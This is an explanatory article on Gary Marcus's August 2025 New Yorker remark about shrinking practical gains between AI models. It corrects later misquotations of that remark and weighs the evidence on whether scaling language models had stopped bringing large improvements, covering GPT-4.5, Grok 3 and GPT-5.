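# Gary Marcus's New Yorker interview on shrinking gains between AI models

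## What Marcus told The New Yorker, and when

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a longtime critic of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In August 2025 he told The New Yorker that he did not hear many companies describe that year's models as much more useful than those of 2024, although the newer models scored higher on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The remark appears in Cal Newport's article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published on 12 August 2025, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5. People have since dated the remark to February 2026 and retold it as a claim that users no longer perceive fundamental differences between models. No New Yorker interview with Marcus from that month has been found, and the retold claim differs from what he said.

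### The wording

Marcus's whole remark is one sentence long. He said that he does not "hear a lot of companies" that use AI calling the 2025 models "a lot more useful to them" than the previous year's, "even though the 2025 models perform better on benchmarks." Marcus said this directly to Newport, who repeated the sentence with the words "Gary Marcus told me" in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, a post on his own website the following week. Wilkins also quoted it word for word in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, for the news site Futurism.

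Newport spoke to Marcus for an essay in the magazine's Open Questions column, which he was writing in place of its regular author. He also spoke to two other sceptics, the technology analyst Ed Zitron and the linguist Emily Bender, and quoted only a few sentences from each of the three. He does not give the question that prompted Marcus's remark, or say which companies Marcus had in mind, or how many.

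Marcus was describing what he hears from companies, and as a well-known sceptic he probably hears more from disappointed customers than from satisfied ones. Companies that gain a real advantage from a new model also have some reason to keep quiet about it. He also set a fairly high standard for improvement, so a company that found the 2025 models somewhat better, but not a lot better, would still support his claim.

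The companies were almost certainly talking about 2025 models released before GPT-5, which was less than a week old. Newport names several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February; Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI; and OpenAI models such as o3-mini and o4-mini-high. OpenAI's o1, which he treats as the start of a new approach to building models, came out in December 2024, so it counts as one of the older models in Marcus's comparison.

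### The later date and the later version

It is unclear where the February 2026 date came from. Marcus did give an interview that month, but to Business Insider. In *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* (2026), dated 13 February, he complained that Matt Shumer, who had written a widely shared essay about the future of AI, had not grappled with the limits of current models. The New Yorker published a long profile of Anthropic that month, Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude?*. It is about how the company's researchers try to understand their own model, by examining its neurons and putting it through psychology experiments, not about customers' opinions of new releases.

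The nearest earlier New Yorker article with Marcus in it is *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025*, from December 2025, also by Newport. It is about agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task of many steps, such as booking a hotel room. Marcus argued in it that language models lack enough understanding of "how things work in the world" to handle open-ended tasks reliably. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* repeated the line that people remembered, about companies "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Marcus was judging whether agents worked at all, not comparing one year's models with the next. Someone may have conflated one of these pieces with the August remark, but that is a guess.

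A wrong date is misleading here because "2025 models" meant something different in August 2025 from what it would have meant six months later, after more releases. Companies' statements about AI had also changed by then, at least in software. The blog that reposted *Gary Marcus calls out viral AI essay as alarmist 'hype'* paired it with a news headline about Spotify, which had announced that its best developers had not written a line of code since December, thanks to AI. One company's boast is weak evidence, but it is the kind of statement Marcus had said he was not hearing much.

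The change in wording alters Marcus's claim more than the change in date does. Marcus cited the experience of companies that use AI. The later version refers to users, which includes anyone with a chatbot on a phone, and the two groups can easily disagree. For example, an office worker may find a new model faster and more pleasant to use, while the firm that pays for it processes no more invoices than before.

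The retold version also uses a different standard. Marcus was talking about usefulness, the value that a company or a worker gets from a model in real work. The retold version is about whether people can notice a difference between models, in their own use or in a blind comparison. That is an odd description of August 2025, because users were noticing differences. Newport reports that within days of GPT-5's release, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back the previous model, GPT-4o, which they liked better. A defender of the retold version could answer that these people missed a familiar manner, and that a difference in manner is not "fundamental". That answer depends on what "fundamental" means, and the word has no agreed definition.

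Marcus also made a weaker claim than the retold version. He hedged twice, with "a lot of companies" and "a lot more useful", so his sentence would still be true if most companies found the newer models a little more useful and a handful found them transformative. The retold version is false if even a modest share of users perceive a fundamental difference between two models.

### Marcus and Newport

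Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He earned his doctorate at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and his early research was on why small children say "breaked" and "goed", which he used to test whether the mind applies rules. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, could not explain thinking unless they were combined with symbol manipulation. Most of what he has said about AI since then follows from that position. He has also founded two companies and sold one of them, Geometric Intelligence, to Uber in 2016.

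His quarrel with the AI industry sharpened in 2022, when he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Many researchers then believed, based on so-called scaling laws, that language models would keep improving as long as developers kept making them larger. Marcus wrote that these were not "universal laws like gravity" but observations "that might not hold forever". Newport quotes him as saying that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Elon Musk were among those who ridiculed the essay, and that nothing else he had written had been ridiculed by so many people or such famous ones. He told Newport that the essay had in effect "excommunicated" him from the field of machine learning.

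Three years later Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, introduced Marcus as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, and Marcus again maintained that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. This history lends the August remark some credibility, because he had warned about scaling when it was unpopular to do so and some insiders had since come round to a similar view. But he had also been predicting a disappointment for years, so one would expect him to report that companies were disappointed. His judgement has not always held up since. In November 2026 mathematicians widely criticised him for amplifying debunked claims against a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic researcher had produced with the company's model Claude.

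Newport is a professor of computer science at Georgetown University and a contributing writer for The New Yorker (NSPR, 2025). He understands the technology, and he wrote the article as a columnist with his own view. In the post on his website, he advised readers to turn their attention away from the "increasingly hyperbolic claims" of technology executives.

### Four terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For instance, Aider Polyglot, which OpenAI cited when it launched GPT-5, tests how well a model edits code in several programming languages. Scores are easy to compare because the tasks and the rule are the same for every model. A score measures how many tasks a model solves, not how much solving them is worth to a company, and Marcus's remark depends on that difference.

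Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of building a language model. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Newport describes the text as more or less the entire internet. The model gains its general language ability and most of its factual knowledge at this stage.

Post-training is any training that comes after that, and it often targets particular kinds of task. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes the better-rated kinds of attempt more likely. Newport also counts letting a model use more computing time on a demanding question as post-training. That happens when someone uses the model, not when a company trains it, though developers usually train a model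 to use the extra time well.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's prediction error to its size, to the amount of text it trains on and to the compute, meaning the amount of calculation, that goes into training. The best-known ones come from a paper of January 2020 by a team at OpenAI under Jared Kaplan, which included Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. For model size, when neither data nor compute is the bottleneck, the law has the form

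L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, N_c is a constant and α is a small exponent, which Kaplan's team measured at about 0.076. Put a model ten times larger into the formula and the error falls by about 16 per cent. Make it ten times larger again and it falls by 16 per cent of what was left, which is a smaller step.

Newport compares this power law to a hockey stick, a curve that suddenly shoots upwards. The comparison is misleading because diminishing returns are part of the formula. People were excited because the error kept falling at a predictable rate over a very wide range of sizes, and because models with lower error turned out to have abilities that smaller ones lacked. The formula covers only the error, not abilities or usefulness to a business. Newport points to an appendix headed "Caveats", in which Kaplan's team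 admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of why any of their laws held.

### GPT-5 and the argument of the article

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. Earlier models had brought large improvements that were obvious to ordinary users. Newport described GPT-4 as a leap for which "you didn't need a bar chart", and many people hoped that GPT-5 would be another. Executives had raised expectations further. That summer Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, each claimed to be close to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and Amodei had told a television interviewer that AI was starting to outdo people "at almost all intellectual tasks".

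OpenAI announced GPT-5 with more than two dozen charts and graphs, and the reception was mixed. Newport describes tests by a popular YouTube reviewer, Mrwhosetheboss. GPT-5 made him a much better chess game with Pokémon as the pieces than a leading OpenAI coding model had, and it wrote a better video script than GPT-4o did. But GPT-4o made a better thumbnail image and birthday invitation, and he easily got GPT-5 to invent facts. He liked a new feature that automatically sends each question to a suitable model, so that users no longer have to choose one from a menu. On Reddit, complaints began within hours, and Altman and his engineers soon answered them in a public question session. Marcus called the release "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Two weeks later, the host of the interview on NSPR listed disappointed consumers, a dip in technology stocks and Altman's own talk of an AI bubble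 as signs of a change in mood.

Newport tries to explain that disappointment in his article. He argues that pre-training ever larger models produced the great leaps up to GPT-4, that this approach then began to yield less, and that the companies turned to post-training, which improves models in narrower ways. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it. GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, and when the next, faster car failed to appear, the engineers became mechanics. In his account, GPT-5 is mainly a package of recently tuned models. Newport quotes Marcus in support, just after citing two studies that cast doubt on how well the newer models reason and just before concluding that post-training has not strengthened models as thoroughly as scaling did. Newport makes the link to post-training himself, since Marcus's quoted sentence is about companies and their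 experience and gives no cause.

People retelling the article tend to leave out two points. First, Newport granted that some of the gains were real. GPT-5 scored higher than earlier models on programming benchmarks, early reviewers agreed that it wrote better code, and he accepted that newer models also write more natural prose. He objected that these improvements felt like a software update. Second, even in the modest future he sketched, in which AI tools advance steadily but gradually, he expected programming and academic work to "change dramatically" and a few occupations, such as voice acting and social-media copywriting, to more or less disappear.

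Marcus thought that AI could still improve, but that the industry had put too much of its effort into one method. He told Newport that with new techniques, artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as the 2030s. Newport defines this as AI that matches or beats people across a wide variety of tasks. The 2030s were as little as five years away when the article appeared, and Newport saw that time as a reprieve that should be used to write effective AI regulation and develop the young field of digital ethics.

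## How Futurism and others reported the remark

Wilkins's article for Futurism was online by 16 August 2025, four days after Newport's. Wilkins quoted Marcus's sentence accurately but made a much broader argument, that AI had more or less stopped improving. The article ran under a headline about "Peak AI" and a line about progress "slowing down to a crawl". To support his argument, he cited a computer scientist at Edinburgh, a survey of AI researchers, an old remark by Bill Gates and a fall in one company's share price. These are all real, but most have little to do with whether new models still get better.

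### What Wilkins attributed to Marcus

According to Wilkins, Marcus thinks GPT-5 is unlikely to be useful as anything more than a "virtual chat-buddy". Nothing like this appears in the New Yorker article. When Newport asked his three sceptics to predict generative AI's effect on the economy, Zitron called it a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar one, and Marcus agreed, adding "maybe a hundred". That is low by the industry's standards, but hard to reconcile with a product that is useful only for companionship. Wilkins may have been drawing on something Marcus wrote elsewhere, but he names no other source and makes the claim just before quoting The New Yorker.

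Wilkins also wrote that models' gains on benchmarks seemed to be slowing down. He gave no source for this either, and it fits poorly with Marcus's remark. Marcus accepted that the 2025 models scored higher, and his point depends on the contrast between those scores and what companies were saying.

Wilkins also misdescribes what Marcus wants instead. He describes a "more practical approach" with a much narrower focus than products for the general consumer. Marcus has long objected to the field's method, and wants neural networks combined with symbol manipulation. His ambitions for the field are not narrow, since he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive in the 2030s.

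Ground News, a site that collects news stories from many outlets, gave readers even less of the original. Its summary of the article contains only Wilkins's opening lines and breaks off partway through his paraphrase that AI does not seem to be getting much better, so it omits Marcus's own sentence. This is one way the later version could have lost its mention of the companies, though nobody has traced how that version arose.

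### "Scalable" AI

Wilkins explained "scalable AI" as an approach that puts "rapid financial growth over useful tech", and he traced the word "scalable" to finance. Investors do call a business scalable when its sales can grow much faster than its costs, but AI researchers use the word to refer to building larger models and training them on more text with more compute.

The 2020 paper by Kaplan's team addressed a technical question. Newport writes that many machine-learning experts at the time expected language models above a certain size to start memorising the answers to their training questions, which would make them less useful in practice. Kaplan's team argued that larger models would keep improving. Someone could accept that result and still believe that the whole industry will go bankrupt.

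Wilkins does have a point about money, because scaling needs a lot of expensive compute. Newport cites a recent article in which Zitron calculated that seven large technology companies had spent 560 billion dollars on AI-related investment in eighteen months and earned about 35 billion from AI. Those figures raise a serious question about whether scaling is profitable, but they do not show whether it improves models, since a model can improve while losing money.

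Wilkins also attributed to Altman a theory that enough spending would bring "near-exponential improvements". The scaling law for model size instead predicts diminishing returns, with each further improvement costing far more than the last.

### Michael Rovatsos on the router

Wilkins quoted one sentence from an essay by Michael Rovatsos, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, whose full argument was more careful. The Conversation first published the essay on 11 August, and the University of Edinburgh also published it as *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*. Rovatsos began with Altman's description of GPT-5 as "a significant step along the path to AGI", which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By comparison, he found the improvements Altman listed unspectacular: better code, somewhat fewer invented facts, and better handling of instructions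 with several steps. He added that GPT-5 scored no more than 42 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, slightly below the 44 per cent reported for Grok 4.

Rovatsos thought the main technical novelty was GPT-5's router, which picks the model for each question and decides how much computing effort to spend. Software companies had already built a business on "taming" language models by prompting one model several times, or several models, and adjusting the instructions until the result was good enough. OpenAI had now built similar methods into its own product. Rovatsos speculated that even the new "deeper reasoning" model, GPT-5 Thinking, might be existing models that OpenAI queried repeatedly and pushed to work harder. From this he concluded that the router "may well be an admission" that language models cannot improve much further towards AGI.

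That inference is rather weak, because a company might build a router however fast its models were improving. A router saves money by sending easy questions to cheap models, and it spares users a confusing menu. Rovatsos also described language models as in effect a "humongous table of stimuli and responses". This can only be a loose metaphor, because no table could hold an entry for every prompt people might write, and a model has to compute its answers to new ones.

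The passage Wilkins quoted from Rovatsos is mainly about how researchers might design AI differently. Rovatsos had just compared the router with "meta-reasoning", a line of AI research from the 1990s in which a program reasons about how much more reasoning is worth doing. He gave the example of a route planner, which should stop looking at some point because each further hundred routes it considers may improve on its best one by only 5 per cent. Researchers in that tradition also broke hard problems into smaller ones for specialised components. Rovatsos wrote only that it is "possible" that GPT-5 marks a shift which might end the building of ever more complicated models nobody can understand, even if it is not a return to this older approach. Wilkins replaced the clause about the older approach with an ellipsis. Without it, the remark reads like a forecast that AI will stop improving.

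Rovatsos thought it hard to say whether such a shift would lead to AGI, but he hoped it might let engineers build AI systems they can control. Headlines elsewhere also made his argument sound stronger than it was. Three days after his piece first appeared, the Australian site Startup Daily (2025) ran it and asked in the headline whether progress towards AGI was beginning to "flatline".

### The survey of 475 researchers

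Wilkins wrote that a March survey of 475 AI researchers had concluded that AGI was a "very unlikely" outcome of the current approach. The survey appears in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025). Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI, 76 per cent of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Because that figure combines the two answers, it does not show how many respondents chose "very unlikely". Landymore's earlier Futurism story, *Tip the Scales*, correctly gave both answers.

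The survey had 475 respondents in total, but it covered seventeen topics and they chose which ones to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The 76 per cent is therefore very probably a share of only those who chose to answer the questions on AGI. About two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They were a broad sample of an academic society, with fairly few people from the companies that train the largest models.

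The result still has some value, because a large majority of those who answered doubted that the industry's main strategy would reach its stated goal, and some prominent researchers agreed with them. Fortune (2025) reported alongside the survey that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the people who had ridiculed Marcus in 2022, had said a month earlier that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. In Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped organise the AAAI report, said that the gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4, and that companies had invested too much to admit a mistake.

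Russell's comment supports Wilkins's story better than the survey does. The survey question was about reaching AGI, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" while expecting much better models every year for a decade. It also covered all current approaches, not only language models, and the society published the answers five months before GPT-5 came out. The same report called language models' progress in reasoning impressive, though it stressed that nobody could yet guarantee their reasoning was correct.

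Wilkins did not use another result in the report that bears more directly on Marcus. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. That is close to what Marcus has argued since *The Algebraic Mind*. However, most of those who chose to answer do research that involves reasoning, and they may well think more highly of symbolic methods than their colleagues do.

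### What Bill Gates said in 2023

Wilkins presented Gates as an early doubter who had said in 2023 that "scalable AI" had reached a plateau. Gates had made a narrower claim to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that October. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he saw many reasons to think that GPT technology had reached a plateau. He called the jump in quality from GPT-2 to GPT-4 "incredible" and did not expect the next model to repeat it. He also said that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, were convinced GPT-5 would be significantly better than GPT-4, and admitted he could be wrong.

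Gates still expected AI to become more useful, even if its raw ability had levelled off. He thought developers would make it cheaper and more reliable within two to five years, enough for uses such as drug development and health advice.

After GPT-5's poor reception, the old interview circulated again. Woznicki, in *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution*, presented Gates's remark as a prediction that had come true. Whether it had depends on which model GPT-5 is compared with. Gates was comparing it with GPT-4, from March 2023, whereas many disappointed users in August 2025 were comparing it with models they had been using the week before.

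Gates's view had also changed by then. On 1 August 2025, about two weeks before Wilkins's article, *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that 'surprises' even him* (Coacci, 2025) quoted him from a CNN interview: "It's improving at a rate that surprises me." He gave the example of deep research, a feature that gathers and summarises sources on a complicated question, which he was using a few times a day. He still thought AI could not do the most complex coding, and noted that experts disagreed about whether that was one or two years away or more like ten. Anyone who cites Gates on the pace of AI in August 2025 ought to cite this interview, which suggests rapid progress rather than shrinking gains.

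### Does the headline hold up?

Finally, Wilkins cited a 16 per cent fall in the shares of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for OpenAI. The shares had fallen despite a better-than-expected quarter, and he suggested that this might be the first sign of a bursting bubble. But share prices can fall for many reasons unrelated to the quality of the models, and the Financial Times noted that month that investors were still supporting AI-driven stocks such as Nvidia's.

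The evidence supports a narrower story than the headline. Many AI researchers doubted that scaling current methods would produce AGI, and several well-informed people thought the gains from scaling had shrunk. These findings matter for companies that were raising money on the promise of AGI. But "Peak AI" suggests that the technology has got as good as it will get, and none of the people Wilkins cited said so. Marcus and Rovatsos both thought that progress could continue by other means. "Worried" is also an odd word for Marcus, who had spent years urging the field to change course.

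### Those who saw a slowdown

Many of the other reports rested on better evidence than Wilkins's. On the day GPT-5 launched, the computer scientist David Bader told Puck, in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), that "the improvements are slowing down" and were less dramatic than those of the first couple of releases. He and another researcher, Licato, said that genuine improvements were becoming harder to achieve. Bader was not surprised by GPT-5, so he was hardly reacting to a botched launch. A week later, in the Financial Times article *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Heikkilä, Bradshaw and colleagues (2025) took the "underwhelming" model as a sign of slowing progress and changing competition.

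*AI plateau?* (2025), from the Israeli business site CTech, collected some of the harshest reactions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the GPT-5 launch disappointing and the improvements "much more marginal than I thought". Users had caught GPT-5 counting three b's in "blueberry". When Altman asked Reddit users whether its writing was worse than before, they overwhelmingly said yes. On his blog, Marcus called GPT-5 rushed and "just the latest incremental advance".

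Marcus also offered a cause there, which he did not do in the sentence Newport quoted. He pointed to the Arizona State study that Newport cites, in which researchers trained a model and found that its step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike those in its training data. Marcus saw this failure to generalise as the reason so many attempts at a "GPT-5 level" model had fallen short, and he called it "principled" rather than an accident. If he is right, more training of the same kind would not fix the problem. But one experiment on a model trained for the purpose is weak evidence for such a general claim about commercial systems.

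CTech then treated the return of GPT-4o as a telling defeat because OpenAI had to bring back a "more than two-year-old" model. GPT-4 was that old, but GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was about fifteen months old. Several of the gloomier accounts measured GPT-5's improvement over a recent model and then discussed it as the whole gain since GPT-4.

### Those who rejected the plateau story

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made that objection directly in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. He agreed that GPT-5 was a relatively small advance for a model with that name, but said this was because OpenAI had already released much of the improvement over GPT-4 in o1 and o3. He thought the whole jump from GPT-4 was still very big. If OpenAI had released nothing in between, the same model might have looked like the leap people were waiting for.

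He also reproduced a comment on a chart of the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into one score. The commentator, who posts as Lisan al-Gaib, saw OpenAI slowing down with GPT-5, Anthropic improving steadily and Google breaking through with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but cautioned against reading too much into the numbers. The comparison is a reminder that one company's launch is poor evidence about a whole field, but it does not rebut Marcus, who had already accepted that benchmark scores were rising.

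Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, blamed the router for much of the confusion. In a comment that Willison (2025) highlighted two days after the launch, Mollick said that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, and that the model might even change within a conversation. Only paying users who knew which version to choose could avoid this. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, while at its lowest it ranked below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The router also malfunctioned on launch day, according to CTech. So at least some early reviewers were judging a weaker model than the one in OpenAI's charts.

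The journalist Garrison Lovely was more concerned about the consequences. His Obsolete piece, *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, grouped Newport's article with those in the Financial Times and New Scientist as "obituaries for AI progress". He recalled that two and a half years earlier, the belief that AI was further along than most people realised had helped draw public attention to its risks, and said GPT-5 was now having the opposite effect. This explains why the argument became so heated, but is not in itself a reason to think that progress was continuing.

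Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more technical reply. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he looked at the length of software task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He judged that progress on this measure in 2025 had been on or somewhat above the earlier trend, and took this as evidence against the idea that AI progress had followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off shortly after GPT-4. But he saw no particular reason to expect much faster progress over the next two years, and he thought a slowdown was plausible if reinforcement learning on the same pre-trained model brought diminishing gains. This resembles Newport's worry about mechanics who keep tuning the same car.

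Greenblatt's reply is the strongest of these because it rests on a trend across many models and he names what would change his mind. But the trend is measured on software tasks, so a company that uses AI to answer customers' letters could accept his reply in full and still agree with Marcus.

### Changing the question

Some people accepted that language models might level off and argued about what would follow. In October 2025, Interactivist's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This? (Rolls Eyes)* criticized Newport for using "A.I." and "language model" interchangeably. It drew a comparison with repeated predictions that silicon chips would stop improving, and argued that even if they did, computing could continue on another technology that silicon had helped people invent. Newport does use the terms loosely, but he also reports Marcus's view that new techniques could bring AGI within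 years. Engineers have often got past limits before, but that doesn't help much in judging when they will get past this one.

According to the August essay *We're already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025), Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a great enthusiast for AI, now also argued that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over AGI and concentrate on practical uses of the tools it already had. Brian Basgen, a technology executive at Emerson College, took a similar position in EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025). He thought that language models might be a "plateau technology", one branch of AI that had grown so fast that people mistook it for the whole field, and that other branches would need their own breakthroughs. He still expected language models to transform education and urged universities to decide how students and staff should use them.

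Basgen also reported that Altman, whose company had just released GPT-5, told CNBC on 19 August that the models had "already saturated the chat use case". Altman seems to have meant that ordinary conversation leaves little room for a better model to stand out. His remark is closer to the later claim that users no longer perceive differences than anything Marcus told Newport.

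## Had larger models stopped bringing large gains?

Newport's article also gave a reason to expect only small improvements for some time, and that reason does not depend on what companies or users had noticed by August 2025. He did not set it out as a formal argument, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from larger pre-training, meaning bigger models that learned from more text with more compute.
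2. After GPT-4, larger pre-training brought much smaller gains.
3. Post-training brings only narrow gains.
4. So people should not expect another broad leap for now.

The conclusion also requires that companies have no other good way to improve their models, and Newport does not argue for this. The claim about GPT-3 and GPT-4 holds up well. OpenAI's pre-training did improve little for almost three years, though the company made only one serious attempt to scale it up in that time. The claim about post-training has held up worst.

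### What the scaling law predicts

The scaling laws of 2020 are about prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is about 1.39 if the probability is one in four, 0.69 if it is one in two, and zero if it is one. Researchers average the errors over every token (a word or a piece of one) in a test text and call the result "loss" or "log-perplexity".

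Besides a law for model size, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted one for compute:

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the prediction error, C is the compute used in training and C_c is a constant. The formula applies when developers have plenty of text and choose the best model size for their budget. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. If a model starts with an error of 1.00, training runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger would bring it down to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The improvements are 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09, and each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute.

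On an ordinary graph, this curve drops steeply and then flattens, which is close to the reverse of Newport's hockey stick. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend breaking at the largest sizes they tried, but noted that it must eventually flatten out completely because the error cannot reach zero. A company's shrinking returns in 2024 would therefore show that the law had failed only if the error fell more slowly than the formula predicts.

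It is much harder to say how a given fall in error changes a model's abilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that as models grow, overall error follows a smooth curve, but some tasks improve steadily, others level off and some get worse. They argue that no simple family of formulas covers all these cases. Marcus made a related objection in 2022 and repeated it in a Fortune commentary, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). He wrote that predicting words better is not the same as the deep comprehension that real AI would need. He was right that the scaling law does not predict such comprehension.

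### The leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4

Newport's account of the earlier leaps is mostly right, but he understates how much the models grew. He writes that GPT-3 was ten times larger than GPT-2. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts each GPT release before GPT-5 at roughly a hundred times the size of its predecessor.

The gains were also large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing earns 25 per cent, GPT-2 scored 32.4 per cent, GPT-3 43.9 and GPT-4 86.4, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In the compute formula, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by only about 21 per cent, so a modest fall in error can accompany a doubled test score. People who spoke of hockey sticks may have had such jumps in mind. MMLU could not have shown another jump that large, because GPT-4 was already near the ceiling and about 6.5 per cent of the questions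 contain mistakes.

Post-training was then a small part of the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most language models used to take about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Compute is an imperfect guide to what caused a gain, and a little post-training later turned out to improve models a lot. But larger pre-training is still the obvious explanation for GPT-4's gains.

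### Orion and Grok 3

The case that larger models stopped bringing large gains rests mainly on two models. Newport cites reports in The Information that in the spring of 2024 Altman was telling OpenAI's staff that the company's next big model, code-named Orion, would be markedly better than GPT-4. By the autumn, employees who had tried Orion thought it was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

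Garrison Lovely, who later criticized claims that AI progress was over, took these reports seriously. In The Obsolete Newsletter in November 2024, he relayed that Orion was better with language but perhaps not with code, and that it might cost more to run. OpenAI was also reportedly short of good training text, and when it made up the shortfall with text written by models, Orion came to resemble older models. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) noted that Bloomberg had found similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Lovely observed that Sutskever had an interest in saying this, because he now ran a rival company with much less money to spend on compute.

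OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It is the best available test of larger pre-training in this period, and the results are mixed. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores should rise with compute. Meta released those models within eight months, so they differed mainly in scale. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its scores were on the estimated trend or slightly above it. On this evidence, scaling had worked as well as anyone should have expected. People were disappointed partly because compute had grown only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold in earlier generations.

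Figures that OpenAI published much later are less favourable. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the prediction errors of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The error fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.876 for GPT-4.5, so ten times the compute came with a fall of about 4 per cent, well short of the 11 per cent in the 2020 formula. The comparison is rough, because Kaplan's team measured error on web text and OpenAI measured it on computer code, where the exponent could well be different. Between the two models, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for that.

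GPT-4.5's main problem was probably the competition. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI had found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and had regarded this as "a big disaster". Scaling up pre-training still brought gains, but other methods were bringing larger ones for less money.

xAI trained the other model, Grok 3, on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with many times the computing power that OpenAI had reportedly used for GPT-4. Newport writes that it did not beat its competitors by much. Marcus noted that it had fifteen times the compute of Grok 2 and still made things up. It gave him a confident account of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

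Such errors are good evidence that scale had not made the model reliable. They reveal little about whether scaling had stopped bringing gains, because even if the scaling law held perfectly, fifteen times the compute would lower the error by only about 13 per cent. The comparison with competitors is more informative, because if rivals matched Grok 3 with smaller training runs, they were getting more out of each unit of compute.

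### GPT-5 was not a larger model

GPT-5 did not test larger pre-training, though many people took its reception in August 2025 as confirmation that scaling had failed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first numbered GPT to use less than its immediate predecessor. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training to stay on the old trend.

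Epoch AI's explanation is mostly about cost. In late 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute effectively in post-training, which cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance to roughly a tenth. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI spent about $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would have produced an equally good model. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate, and it varies by benchmark.

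OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while Anthropic was ahead in coding. It expected the saving to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total. Companies would then have to do bigger training runs again.

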